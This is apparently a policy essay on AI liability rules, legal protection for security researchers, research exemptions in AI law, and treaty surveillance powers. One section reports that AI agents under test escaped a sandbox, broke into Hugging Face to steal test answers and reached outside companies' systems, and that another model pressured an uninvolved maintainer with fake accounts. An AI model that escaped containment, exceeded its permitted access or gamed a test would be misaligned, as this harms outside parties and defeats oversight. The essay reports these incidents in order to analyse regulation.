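Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)). VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that under the RISE Act, a similar US Senate bill, developers would lose their protection from lawsuits if they acted recklessly or failed to update their published documentation within 30 days of finding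 a flaw. Doctors and lawyers who use a developer's model would remain responsible for their own work.

Developers understandably prefer this standard because it protects a careful company from ruin over something it could not foresee. But it also gives companies a reason not to test, because a company that tests a model, finds that it can hack banks and releases it anyway is easier to call reckless than one that never ran the test. A recklessness rule therefore needs a separate duty to run tests that are good enough to find the danger.

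A duty of care removes the advantage of not looking for a model's dangers, since a court asks what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would place such a duty on developers and deployers (Stone, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). This approach is weaker in a treaty, because courts in forty countries would each decide what "reasonable" means, with few earlier cases to guide them.

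Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it took every precaution. A model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The rule suits the warehouse case, where there may have been no careless decision. It also gives the developer a reason to reduce risks that regulators have not thought of.

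The SAFE AI Act draft would bring part of this into federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes its liability rules as "ambitious" because developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As a third party, the supplier in the example could claim from the developer under such a rule without establishing anyone's intent. Representative Lori Trahan's separate CLAIM Act draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

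A treaty that borrowed the word "unintended" would have to specify whose intention counts. If it means unintended by the developer, the rule covers a criminal who uses the model to rob a bank, since the developer did not intend that either. If it means unintended by anyone, the rule covers only what the agent does on its own initiative, and a developer would have a strong incentive to argue that some user had wanted the result. The narrower meaning fits the gap in the cybercrime treaties, because they already cover the criminal.

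Strict liability can also fall on the wrong company. In the warehouse case, for example, the deployer left the password where the agent could find it. A product liability bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. That exception could decide most cases involving open-weight models, and developers would struggle to call retraining unforeseeable when they publish weights partly so that people can retrain them.

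The victim may also be unable to recover damages from a foreign developer. Under the AI LEAD Act, another US proposal, a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, and can then try to recover the money from the developer (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). That helps the victim but can leave a small business paying for harm caused by a foreign laboratory's model.

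States have agreed on strict liability before. Nuclear accident treaties dating from the 1960s make a plant's operator pay without proof of fault, normally up to a capped sum that it must insure. A 1972 convention makes the launching state itself liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. Canada claimed under it after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over its north in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, which would give each government a financial reason to supervise its laboratories, including secret ones. However, an AI agent would be harder to trace than the satellite was, and no sum that a company or most states could pay would cover a pandemic.

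## Legal protection for security research

The security experts' letter had requested an exemption for researchers. The treaty instead includes one item on researchers in Article 53's list of ways to prevent cybercrime, alongside awareness campaigns and support for victims. A researcher on trial could not use that item as a defence, so her protection depends on national law. A few countries have passed laws to protect researchers, and others are considering them.

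### What Article 53 gives researchers

Article 53(3) lists measures that states "may" take. Item (e) is "recognizing the contributions of the legitimate activities of security researchers". A government can ignore the item, or satisfy it by thanking researchers in a speech. The rest of the item narrows what a government is invited to recognise:

- **Purpose.** The activities must be intended "solely" to improve security. Most researchers have other motives too. A doctoral student wants a thesis, and a bug-bounty hunter wants the cash reward that a company offers for reporting a flaw.
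- **Beneficiary.** The activities must improve the security of "service providers' products, services and customers". Article 2 defines a service provider as an organisation that lets people communicate through computers, or that handles data for such a service or its users. An email company qualifies, but a maker of insulin pumps probably does not.
- **Place.** The clause ends with "located within the territory of the State Party". Those words may limit only the customers, or the products and services as well. On the second reading, Chile need not recognise a Chilean's work on a service run from Japan.
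- **National law.** Recognition applies only "to the extent permitted and subject to the conditions prescribed by domestic law". If a country forbids all uninvited testing, it has no uninvited testing to recognise.

Negotiators also narrowed a neighbouring item that matters to researchers who publish. In the 2023 drafts it covered the freedom to "seek, receive, publish and disseminate" information about cybercrime, according to *AHC 6th to 7th drafts compared* (2024). The United Nations (2024) draft of 7 August, from the last week of the talks, refers to the freedom to "seek, receive and impart public information", and a flaw that a researcher has just discovered is not yet public.

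### How the clause entered the text

The treaty drafts did not mention security researchers until late in the negotiations. A United Nations negotiating document of December 2022 listed many preventive measures, including quality control for software, but did not mention researchers, and neither did the drafts of May and November 2023. The closest item concerned programmes to steer people at risk of becoming offenders towards lawful uses of their skills.

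On 31 January 2024, El Salvador proposed a measure to protect people who hack without criminal intent, according to the machine-generated summary in Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Consultation* (2024). Six days later, the chair's next draft, the United Nations' *Further revised draft text of the convention* (2024), offered researchers recognition. It already included the word "solely" and the limits on beneficiary and place, but it did not mention domestic law.

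Some governments objected even to that, so the chair added "to the extent permitted by domestic law". In its *Oral Statement UN Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime Reconvened Concluding Session* (2024), delivered on 30 July, the digital rights group Access Now pointed out that researchers do not work only for service providers and do not always have permission in advance. It asked delegates to drop the clause's service-provider limit and to remove "authorized" from the clause on testing in the misuse-of-devices article.

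The committee narrowed the clause the next day. Iran complained that the term "security researchers" was vague, according to the machine transcript in Digital Watch's *(6th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024). Vietnam proposed adding the reference to conditions set by domestic law. Its delegate said researchers should, for example, have to contact a system's owner and declare their activities and any flaws they found. The chair heard no objections and declared the clause agreed.

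Vietnam's concern was reasonable, since a careless test can shut down a working system, and Belgium and Portugal impose similar conditions in their own laws. But Belgian law protects researchers who meet its conditions from punishment, whereas meeting Vietnam's conditions earns them only recognition.

Deborah McCarthy, who led the American delegation, later said that her team got "some language inserted" but that the protections were weaker than she would have liked (The Record's *UN cybercrime treaty lead negotiator*). Ilona Cohen called the clause a positive step that "falls far short" of encouraging legal protection (CyberScoop's *The UN cybercrime convention threatens security research*). She is the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a bug-bounty company whose business depends on researchers being free to work. Russia began the push for the treaty, but the Russian security company Kaspersky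 agrees that the text leaves testers open to unfair prosecution (Kaspersky's *Operationalizing the UN Convention against Cybercrime*).

Cohen expects the greatest effect in countries with less-developed cybercrime laws, because their legislators may copy the treaty's wording. If they copy the offences in Articles 7 to 10 and add nothing, they will have a modern hacking law with no protection for researchers.

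### Evidence of a chilling effect

Critics argue that broad hacking laws frighten honest researchers into silence. Most of the published evidence is individual cases. EFF describes a 2008 lawsuit in which Boston's transit authority used a cybercrime law against three students who planned a talk on flaws in the subway's fare system. A judge temporarily barred the talk, and the conference ended before another judge lifted the order.

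In Germany, a freelance programmer investigating a client's software problem in 2021 found a password stored in plain text. It gave access to a database with the details of about 700,000 online shoppers. He reported the flaw, and the police seized his equipment. A court in Jülich fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and he lost his appeal in Aachen.

In another German case, the Christian Democratic Union filed a criminal complaint in 2021 against Lilith Wittmann, who had reported a flaw in its campaign app. The party withdrew the complaint and apologised, but the Chaos Computer Club announced that it would no longer report flaws to the party.

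Some of the cases are less clear than campaigners suggest. EFF also lists a Canadian whom prosecutors charged in 2014 after he demonstrated a widely known flaw that affected the tax agency's website. He said his intentions were good, but police alleged that he had used the flaw to extract private data, and the agency reported the theft of about 900 people's social insurance numbers.

Surveys suggest that fear of legal action is common among security researchers. In a 2016 survey organised by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw, though 92% said they generally coordinated disclosure in some way. In a 2020 British survey, 80% of security professionals said they had worried about breaking the law in their work. That survey's sponsors included CyberUp,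 a campaign to change the law.

This evidence shows that researchers worry and that some have changed their behaviour, but not how much security suffers as a result. People who answer such surveys tend to care about the subject, and nobody can count the flaws that researchers kept to themselves or never looked for. Prosecutions seem rare compared with the number of flaws people report, but a single prosecution can deter many people, especially amateurs who have no employer to pay a lawyer.

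### Prosecutors' policy, defence and exemption

The weakest useful protection is a promise by prosecutors not to bring charges. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main American hacking law. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the law.

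A department can adopt or withdraw such a policy without legislation. The American policy gives defendants no rights in court, does not bind state prosecutors, and does not stop companies from suing. It would not have helped the Boston students, because the transit authority brought a civil case.

A defence at trial gives researchers firmer protection, since a court must consider it whatever the prosecutor thinks. Guinchard (2022), a legal scholar, proposes a public-interest defence for offences against computers and data, arguing that criminal law should recognise good reasons for breaking into a computer through defences rather than through the definitions of offences. A judge can then weigh circumstances that legislators did not foresee. But police may search a researcher's home and seize her computers long before a judge hears the defence, and she may have to pay for a trial before she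 is acquitted.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no such defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and report flaws, provided they respect certain safeguards.

In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft that proposed changing the offence itself. Access would not count as unauthorised if it was necessary to find a flaw and the researcher intended to tell someone who could fix it. The governing coalition collapsed within days of the draft's publication. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security research while preventing abuse.

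Belgium and Portugal have gone furthest by exempting anyone who meets a list of conditions. The Belgian rules took effect in February 2023, and Parliament tightened the deadlines in 2024. Portugal added its exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025.

| Rule | Effect | Reporting | Limits on the test | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors should not charge | No deadline | Must be designed to avoid harm | No extortion |
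| German draft, 2024 | Access is not "unauthorised" | Researcher must intend to inform someone who can fix the flaw | Only what is necessary to find the flaw | No specific rule |
| Belgium, 2023 | No offence under the listed provisions | To the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, now within 24 hours, with full details within 72 | Only what is necessary and proportionate | No intent to defraud or harm |
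| Portugal, 2025 | Illegal access and interception not punishable | To the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, immediately | No disruption, phishing, password theft or malware | No gain beyond normal professional pay |

Portugal also requires the researcher to keep any data she obtained confidential and to delete it within ten days after the flaw is fixed. In Belgium she may not publish the flaw without the cybersecurity centre's agreement. The Belgian rule removes the usual way to press a company that ignores a report, but it also keeps criminals from learning of the flaw before the company repairs it.

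Conditions this precise can exclude honest amateurs. The patient who changed a digit in a clinic's web address and reported the flaw that evening did everything most people would expect of her. But if she has never heard of the national cybersecurity centre, she may miss the Belgian deadline and lose her protection. In Portugal, she would also have difficulty showing that she was looking for flaws and was not merely curious. The American policy has no reporting deadline and would probably suit her better, even though it is the weaker form of protection.

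### Criminals who claim to be researchers

Police and prosecutors worry that hackers they catch will claim to have been doing research. The worry has some basis. In 2016 two men copied the records of 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug-bounty programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Both men later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit extortion, and a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

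The Belgian and Portuguese conditions would have excluded those two men on several grounds. They took far more data than they needed to prove that the flaw existed, asked for money to delete the data, and did not report the flaw to any authority. A court can check each of these facts in server logs and emails, whereas under a rule based only on good faith it would have to guess at motives.

Prompt reporting best separates researchers from criminals, because a thief gains little from giving a government office his name and a description of his method. The hardest case is someone the police catch before the reporting deadline. A man arrested three hours after entering a bank's network can say that he was about to report it. The limits on data and technique then matter more, because they apply from the first minute. If he has installed malware or copied the customer list, he is not protected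 even if he intended to report.

Reporting is risky even for honest researchers, because a report to the authorities amounts to a signed admission that the researcher entered the system. If she misjudged what was "proportionate", the report is evidence against her.

The choice of recipient also matters, because a government that learns of an unrepaired flaw can warn the people at risk, or its intelligence service can exploit the flaw. Since 2021, China has required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. It also forbids people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Researchers who distrust their government may prefer to stay silent, so a duty to report to the state could itself deter them.

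### When the researcher crosses a border

If the patient lives in Belgium and meets every Belgian condition, but the clinic's server turns out to be in a country with no exemption, prosecutors there can charge her. Whether they can have her extradited depends largely on dual criminality, the condition that her act be a crime in both countries.

A researcher from Belgium has a good argument against extradition, because Belgium's exemption means that what she did is not an offence at home. An American who relies on the Justice Department's policy has still done something the statute forbids, so her act is an offence in both countries. The US government might refuse to extradite her for other reasons, but the policy gives her no legal ground to resist. Defences offer less protection than an exemption but more than a policy, since courts differ on whether to consider them at the extradition stage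 or leave them for the trial. This counts against Guinchard's preference for defences over changes to the offence. The German draft's approach, in which the act is never unauthorised, would be easier to raise in an extradition hearing.

Even an exemption would not fully protect her. Within the European Union, courts do not check dual criminality for "computer-related crime" if the act carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the state seeking the suspect. The Belgian court could still refuse to surrender her because she acted partly in Belgium, but the exemption alone would not guarantee a refusal. Under the Budapest Convention, a state generally has to preserve data at another state's request without checking dual criminality, so foreign investigators could have her records preserved while the case was pending. And if she travelled to the clinic's country, the police there could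 arrest her under their own law.

The legal protection that works in the most countries is the consent of the system's owner. The treaties' offences require a person to act without right, so consent is an answer to a charge in any country that has copied them faithfully. Many organisations now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells strangers what they may test and how to report what they find. Cohen notes that in 2020 the United States directed all its federal agencies to adopt one. Such a policy partly meets the experts' objection that nobody can ask permission to find an unknown flaw, because it permits searching in general. But an owner can permit access only to systems it controls, which may not include a supplier's servers, and the organisations with the worst security are unlikely to have a policy.

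Only a rule shared between states would reliably protect researchers who test systems without the owners' permission. Guinchard therefore proposes writing the public-interest defence into the Budapest Convention and the EU's directive on attacks against information systems. HackerOne (2024) asked UN members to create protections in their own laws as they implement the new convention. Cohen suggested that the United States make some of its aid for digital projects conditional on a promise not to prosecute good-faith researchers. One of the two agencies she had in mind, the US Agency for International Development, has since closed.

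Separate national laws would help, but a researcher whose work touches several countries would have to satisfy all of them. If she finds a flaw in a program used in Belgium and Portugal, she may have to report it to two cybersecurity centres and several owners, under different deadlines. If she works from China, Chinese law may forbid her to report to the two centres, and she would then lose the exemptions in both countries.

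## Exempting AI safety research

AI research can create the danger it studies, whereas a security researcher who finds a flaw in a clinic's website and reports it makes the site no more dangerous. Training a more capable model is research, and when a company's staff measure how well the model hacks, they switch off its safeguards and have it attack a target.

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers who worried about AI pursuing the wrong goals helped develop the method, and companies then used it to turn text predictors into products such as ChatGPT. A company could honestly call its work on this method safety research, product development or both.

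An agreement that exempted all research would therefore exempt the developers it was meant to restrain. But a very narrow exemption could leave companies as the only testers of their own models, because a large company can afford to apply for a licence and hire lawyers to keep it, while a university group may give up.

### The research exclusions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (AI Act Explorer, *Article 2*). Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

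EU lawmakers explained in Recital 25 of the AI Act that they wanted the exemption to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. They also extended the pre-release exclusion to "product-oriented" research, so a company working on its next commercial model benefits as much as a university does.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the words "sole purpose" make the exemption in Article 2(6) narrow. A general-purpose model that a company uses to speed up its own AI research has other uses too, so it does not qualify for the exemption. Separating scientific research from product research is harder, since the Act defines neither. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which has lighter rules for scientific work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance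 a year. That regulation treats research related to product development separately.

On that analogy, two kinds of AI safety work would count as scientific. One is the study of "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can examine the failure. The other is interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs internally. A better training method, or a way to use chips more efficiently, would count as product research.

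Pistillo identifies two ways the analogy fails. A limit on scale would exclude some real science, because scientific projects can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose doesn't give a clear dividing line either, because a new learning method that begins as pure science may become the basis of a company's next generation of models.

He also argues that Article 2(8) stops protecting a model once the developer starts using it, even if only its own staff have access. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If internal use did not count, the Act could cover modest in-house systems and miss the most capable ones. The Commission's guidelines partly support this view. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for a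 product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

The exclusions can still cover too little or too much. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers inside or outside the EU who publish their models and code may fall outside the exceptions and have to meet all the relevant duties. Companies, however, can arrange their work to fit an exemption. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call such conduct "avoision" because it lies between lawful avoidance and evasion. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, suggests that a company might do this by running the system offshore, feeding live data into a simulated environment,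 or splitting a model across several systems. A small academic group that posts a weak model online could therefore have more legal duties than a company that keeps a much stronger one in testing.

### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. It had turned off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape the sandbox, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16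 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

Similar reports followed. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google said in September that a Gemini model had got into three outside companies' computers during a hacking test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had looked up information on the web and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, also reported that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

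The companies have a good argument that Article 2(8) exempts these tests, since it excludes testing before release. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data, which suggests a trial deliberately held there, and OpenAI had planned to keep its tests inside a controlled environment.

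Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act could not create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world. The EU's Code of Practice gives his position some support, because it requires developers of covered models to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as these tests, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act needs updating if the broad reading of the exclusion is correct.

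If testing a model places it on the market, as the Commission suggests, an exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market covers almost nothing. A narrower reading would exempt the test until the agent reaches somebody else's system. This would keep ordinary laboratory work exempt, but the Act's duties would begin only after the escape, too late to require the precautions that might have prevented it. The exclusion also doesn't cover a model already on the market, so the law could treat the two models in OpenAI's test differently, depending on when Sol became available in Europe.

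*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The first requests covered, among other subjects, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The possible fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

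American state laws have a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories in that definition require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer, but only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and only if the incident shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

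The exception for evaluations is sensible, because without it a company could have to report its successful tests for deception. It probably would not have excused OpenAI, whose test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement to show catastrophic risk is the larger obstacle. Arnold and Llerena object that reports exist to supply the information needed to judge that risk, so a law should not demand the judgment first. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's escape was reportable under the EU Act but later incidents may not be.

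Government testers can lose control of a test too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates leading models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had no connection with the test. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that no harm resulted.

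### The Council of Europe's exclusion

The Council of Europe's AI convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, but its exception to this exclusion is broader than the EU's. The convention still applies if testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", as a Commission proposal on EU Monitor summarises it, so it can apply before any harm occurs. For example, a team that runs a hacking agent without safeguards on a machine connected to a hospital's network has created the potential for harm, even if the agent never attacks the hospital.

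That wording would need changes in an agreement on dangerous capabilities. Stealing test answers from a company is a crime, but it is not obviously an interference with human rights or democracy. "Potential" is also too broad. A tester can rarely prove that a powerful model could not escape, so a strict reader could conclude that no serious test is exempt. A drafter could instead ask whether the test could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm outside the test environment.

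The convention encourages a partial remedy. Its Article 13 calls on states to set up controlled environments where developers can build and test AI systems under the supervision of public authorities, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Those authorities could then attest to the precautions a developer took there.

### Safe harbours for independent testers

People outside AI companies mostly test models already on sale, and they are more likely to lose their accounts than to be prosecuted. Terms of service usually forbid customers to seek harmful answers, but safety testers have to seek them, and automated systems may suspend their accounts for it. In the winter of 2023–24, Midjourney suspended the account of Reid Southen, a film artist who was investigating how closely its image generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films.

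In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises, called safe harbours, to researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. Under the legal safe harbour, companies would not sue these researchers. Under the technical safe harbour, companies would not suspend their accounts. To prevent favouritism, a company could let universities or another independent body decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

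Changes to criminal law would not solve this problem. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have let AI researchers bypass technical protections, partly because the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. National safe harbours for hackers leave the same gap, because an AI company can close an account without accusing anyone of an offence.

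Longpre and a larger group extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), calling for standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a centre to pass reports to every affected developer. Developers need such a centre because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher to keep his account, but he would gain little. A safe harbour of this kind lets him keep trying to get past the safeguards but leaves them in place. The company can still block dangerous answers and require him to report what he finds. The greater risk is that a tester will publish a working method for extracting weapons instructions before the company has fixed the flaw, so the safe harbour should protect only testers who first disclose flaws privately.

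The proposal's weakness is that companies would write and enforce the rules for their own critics. An international agreement could require each state to make its developers offer these protections. Developers would have to spend some time on monitoring, but the clause would not free them from any safety duty.

### Authorised testing for child-abuse images

Some tests are illegal even with the company's full cooperation. In Britain, making or possessing indecent images of children is a crime with narrow exceptions, so a developer generally can't ask its image generator for them to see whether the safeguards work. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise certain organisations to run these tests. The organisations would include AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation,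 a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The bill also included an offence of possessing AI tools made or adapted to produce such images.

Requiring testers to get permission beforehand defeats most false claims to be testing, because police who catch someone with a collection of images can look up whether he was authorised. But ministers choose the testers, so an independent researcher they don't choose has no lawful way to check a company's assurances.

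The model suits tests in which the forbidden output is easy to recognise, harmful in itself and of interest to few legitimate testers. Attempts to obtain detailed instructions for a biological weapon fit that description fairly well. Hacking tests don't, because many administrators and security firms have ordinary reasons to run them.

### Vetted access for security professionals

Companies have begun to choose which individual users get access to AI hacking capabilities, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos and OpenAI does with Astra's most advanced functions. Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU* lists staged access, vetted users and monitoring for misuse among the measures that EU guidance on systemic risk suggests.

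Vetting can release much more capability than a safe harbour does, because the developer knows who each user is, can watch what they do and can cut them off. The same control lets the developer keep out critics and competitors. A hospital with no security staff may never hear of the programme, although it needs protection as much as a bank does. Governments can also override the developer's choices, as the US Commerce Department did with Mythos in June 2026. An independent body of the kind Longpre and colleagues suggested could vet users under published criteria, with a right of appeal.

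Vetted access applies to users outside the company. It doesn't determine what the developer may do, because the developer's own staff already have the unrestricted model.

### A draft treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has long argued that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition at its center. States would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's.

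The draft would also prohibit some research at any scale. It mainly targets work that advances AI towards superintelligence, such as more efficient training methods, and work that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to train large models across scattered ordinary computers. Without such a rule, a limit on computing power would become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, after two years a run of 10^24 operations achieves what used to take 9 × 10^24, which is close to the EU's threshold.

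The AI Act exempts research before release, with some exceptions. By contrast, MIRI's draft treaty would forbid large training runs or subject them to monitoring unless the treaty's technical body allowed an exception. The draft mentions safety evaluations and medical technology as possible exceptions. A developer would therefore have to convince that body that its safety project deserved one.

Critics object that the ban would stop useful safety work. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that some of the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. MIRI's researchers accept that loss because they think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and a mistake with one could be irreversible. The draft would leave existing models in use, so researchers could keep studying them. The main dispute is over how much they can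 learn from those models about stronger ones.

The research ban would also be hard to enforce. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but a few people may be able to develop a more efficient algorithm with a modest number of experiments. Checking compliance would mean looking into what scientists read, write and say to one another, which would clearly harm academic freedom. The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book in which two MIRI researchers argued for a halt, warned that a badly implemented one could do harm. If the leaders stopped, laggards would have time to catch up, and more competitors would be in the race if development later resumed. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

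### Choosing the basis for an exemption

Drafters can base an exemption on who the tester is, who employs her, why she is doing the work, how much computing power it needs, or how well she contains it.

| Basis | Example | How someone could abuse it | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Vetted users of Mythos | Pass the vetting, then misuse or sell the access | Newcomers and amateurs |
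| Institution | Britain's authorised testers | Use the status to cover other work | Independent researchers |
| Purpose | AI Act, Article 2(6) | Describe product work as science | Researchers with mixed aims |
| Computing | MIRI's limit of 10^22 operations | Split a run, or use better algorithms | Safety work that needs large new models |
| Containment | Article 2(8)'s limit on real-world tests | Overstate the strength of a sandbox | Groups without secure facilities |

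An exemption based on purpose is the easiest to abuse. A court can check a hacker's claim to be a researcher against server logs, but a model trained for safety research may have the same weights as one trained for sale. A company may also be truthful when it gives a scientific purpose, then change its mind after training the model.

Computing limits are harder to cheat, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. They also spare most academic work without making anyone apply for an exemption. But they restrict training, and OpenAI's agents came from models it had already trained. The danger in July 2026 came from running those models with the safeguards off, which takes far less computing than training them.

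Lists of people and institutions stop impostors, since anyone can check a name, but they work less well against insiders. The leading developers have the strongest claim to be listed as qualified institutions, and they are also the organisations an agreement would most need to restrain. The British institute would also qualify for almost any list, yet its test still reached an outsider.

Requiring containment is the best protection against bad-faith claims to the exemption, because whether a test was contained doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Once an agent is inside Hugging Face's servers, its owner can't claim the test was contained. Inspectors can also examine a sandbox in advance by checking its network connections and hiring experts to try to break out. They can't guarantee that no agent will escape, since OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw.

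Withdrawing the exemption after every escape would give developers a reason to hide escapes. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a short notice at first and a fuller report later, and letting companies submit some information in anonymous or aggregated form. A treaty could go further and let a tester keep the exemption if she had met the containment standard and reported the escape promptly. Belgium's law for security researchers has a similar condition on prompt reporting.

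The exemption should also match the rule it lifts. A student who probes a public chatbot needs no special permission, only protection from losing her account. A laboratory that tests whether an unrestricted model can help with a virus should be authorised by name, work in an inspected sandbox and have a duty to report. A company that wants to train a model above the agreed limit, and calls the project safety research, should need the same permission as one that plans to sell the model. Some worthwhile safety work would have to wait for that permission, and a treaty body that was slow to grant it could do damage.

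## Limiting the surveillance a definition permits

Governments that agree on a prohibition also need powers to find out who is breaking it, and those powers can reach much further than the prohibition does. Negotiators cut the UN convention's list of offences to eleven, but the treaty requires states to give police investigative powers that apply to evidence of any crime.

### From eleven offences to any crime

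Article 23 requires every state that joins to create the police powers set out in the articles that follow. These are orders to preserve data for up to 90 days (renewable if the state allows it), orders to hand data over (Article 27), searches of computers (Article 28), real-time collection of traffic data (Article 29) and interception of content (Article 30).

The United Nations text applies these powers to three things:

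- the convention's own offences
- other crimes that people commit by means of a computer system
- the collection of electronic evidence of any criminal offence

The last item covers nearly any crime. If a man steals a bicycle and texts his brother about it, the text is electronic evidence of theft, and the police must have the power to obtain it.

The convention limits the surveillance it requires. States need to allow interception of content only for "a range of serious criminal offences", which each state chooses for itself. The powers are also only for "specific criminal investigations or proceedings". According to a note annexed to the UN General Assembly report, an investigation requires reasonable grounds, based on facts, to believe that someone has committed or is committing an offence. The convention therefore does not require states to let police search everyone's messages in the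 hope of finding a crime, although it does not stop a state from allowing that under its own law.

Cooperation between states has a narrower scope. Article 35 covers electronic evidence of the convention's offences and of any "serious crime", while extradition is available only for the convention's offences. But a crime is serious if its maximum sentence is at least four years in prison, and national parliaments set sentences. A government that punishes a kind of speech with up to three years can bring it under Article 35 by raising the maximum to four.

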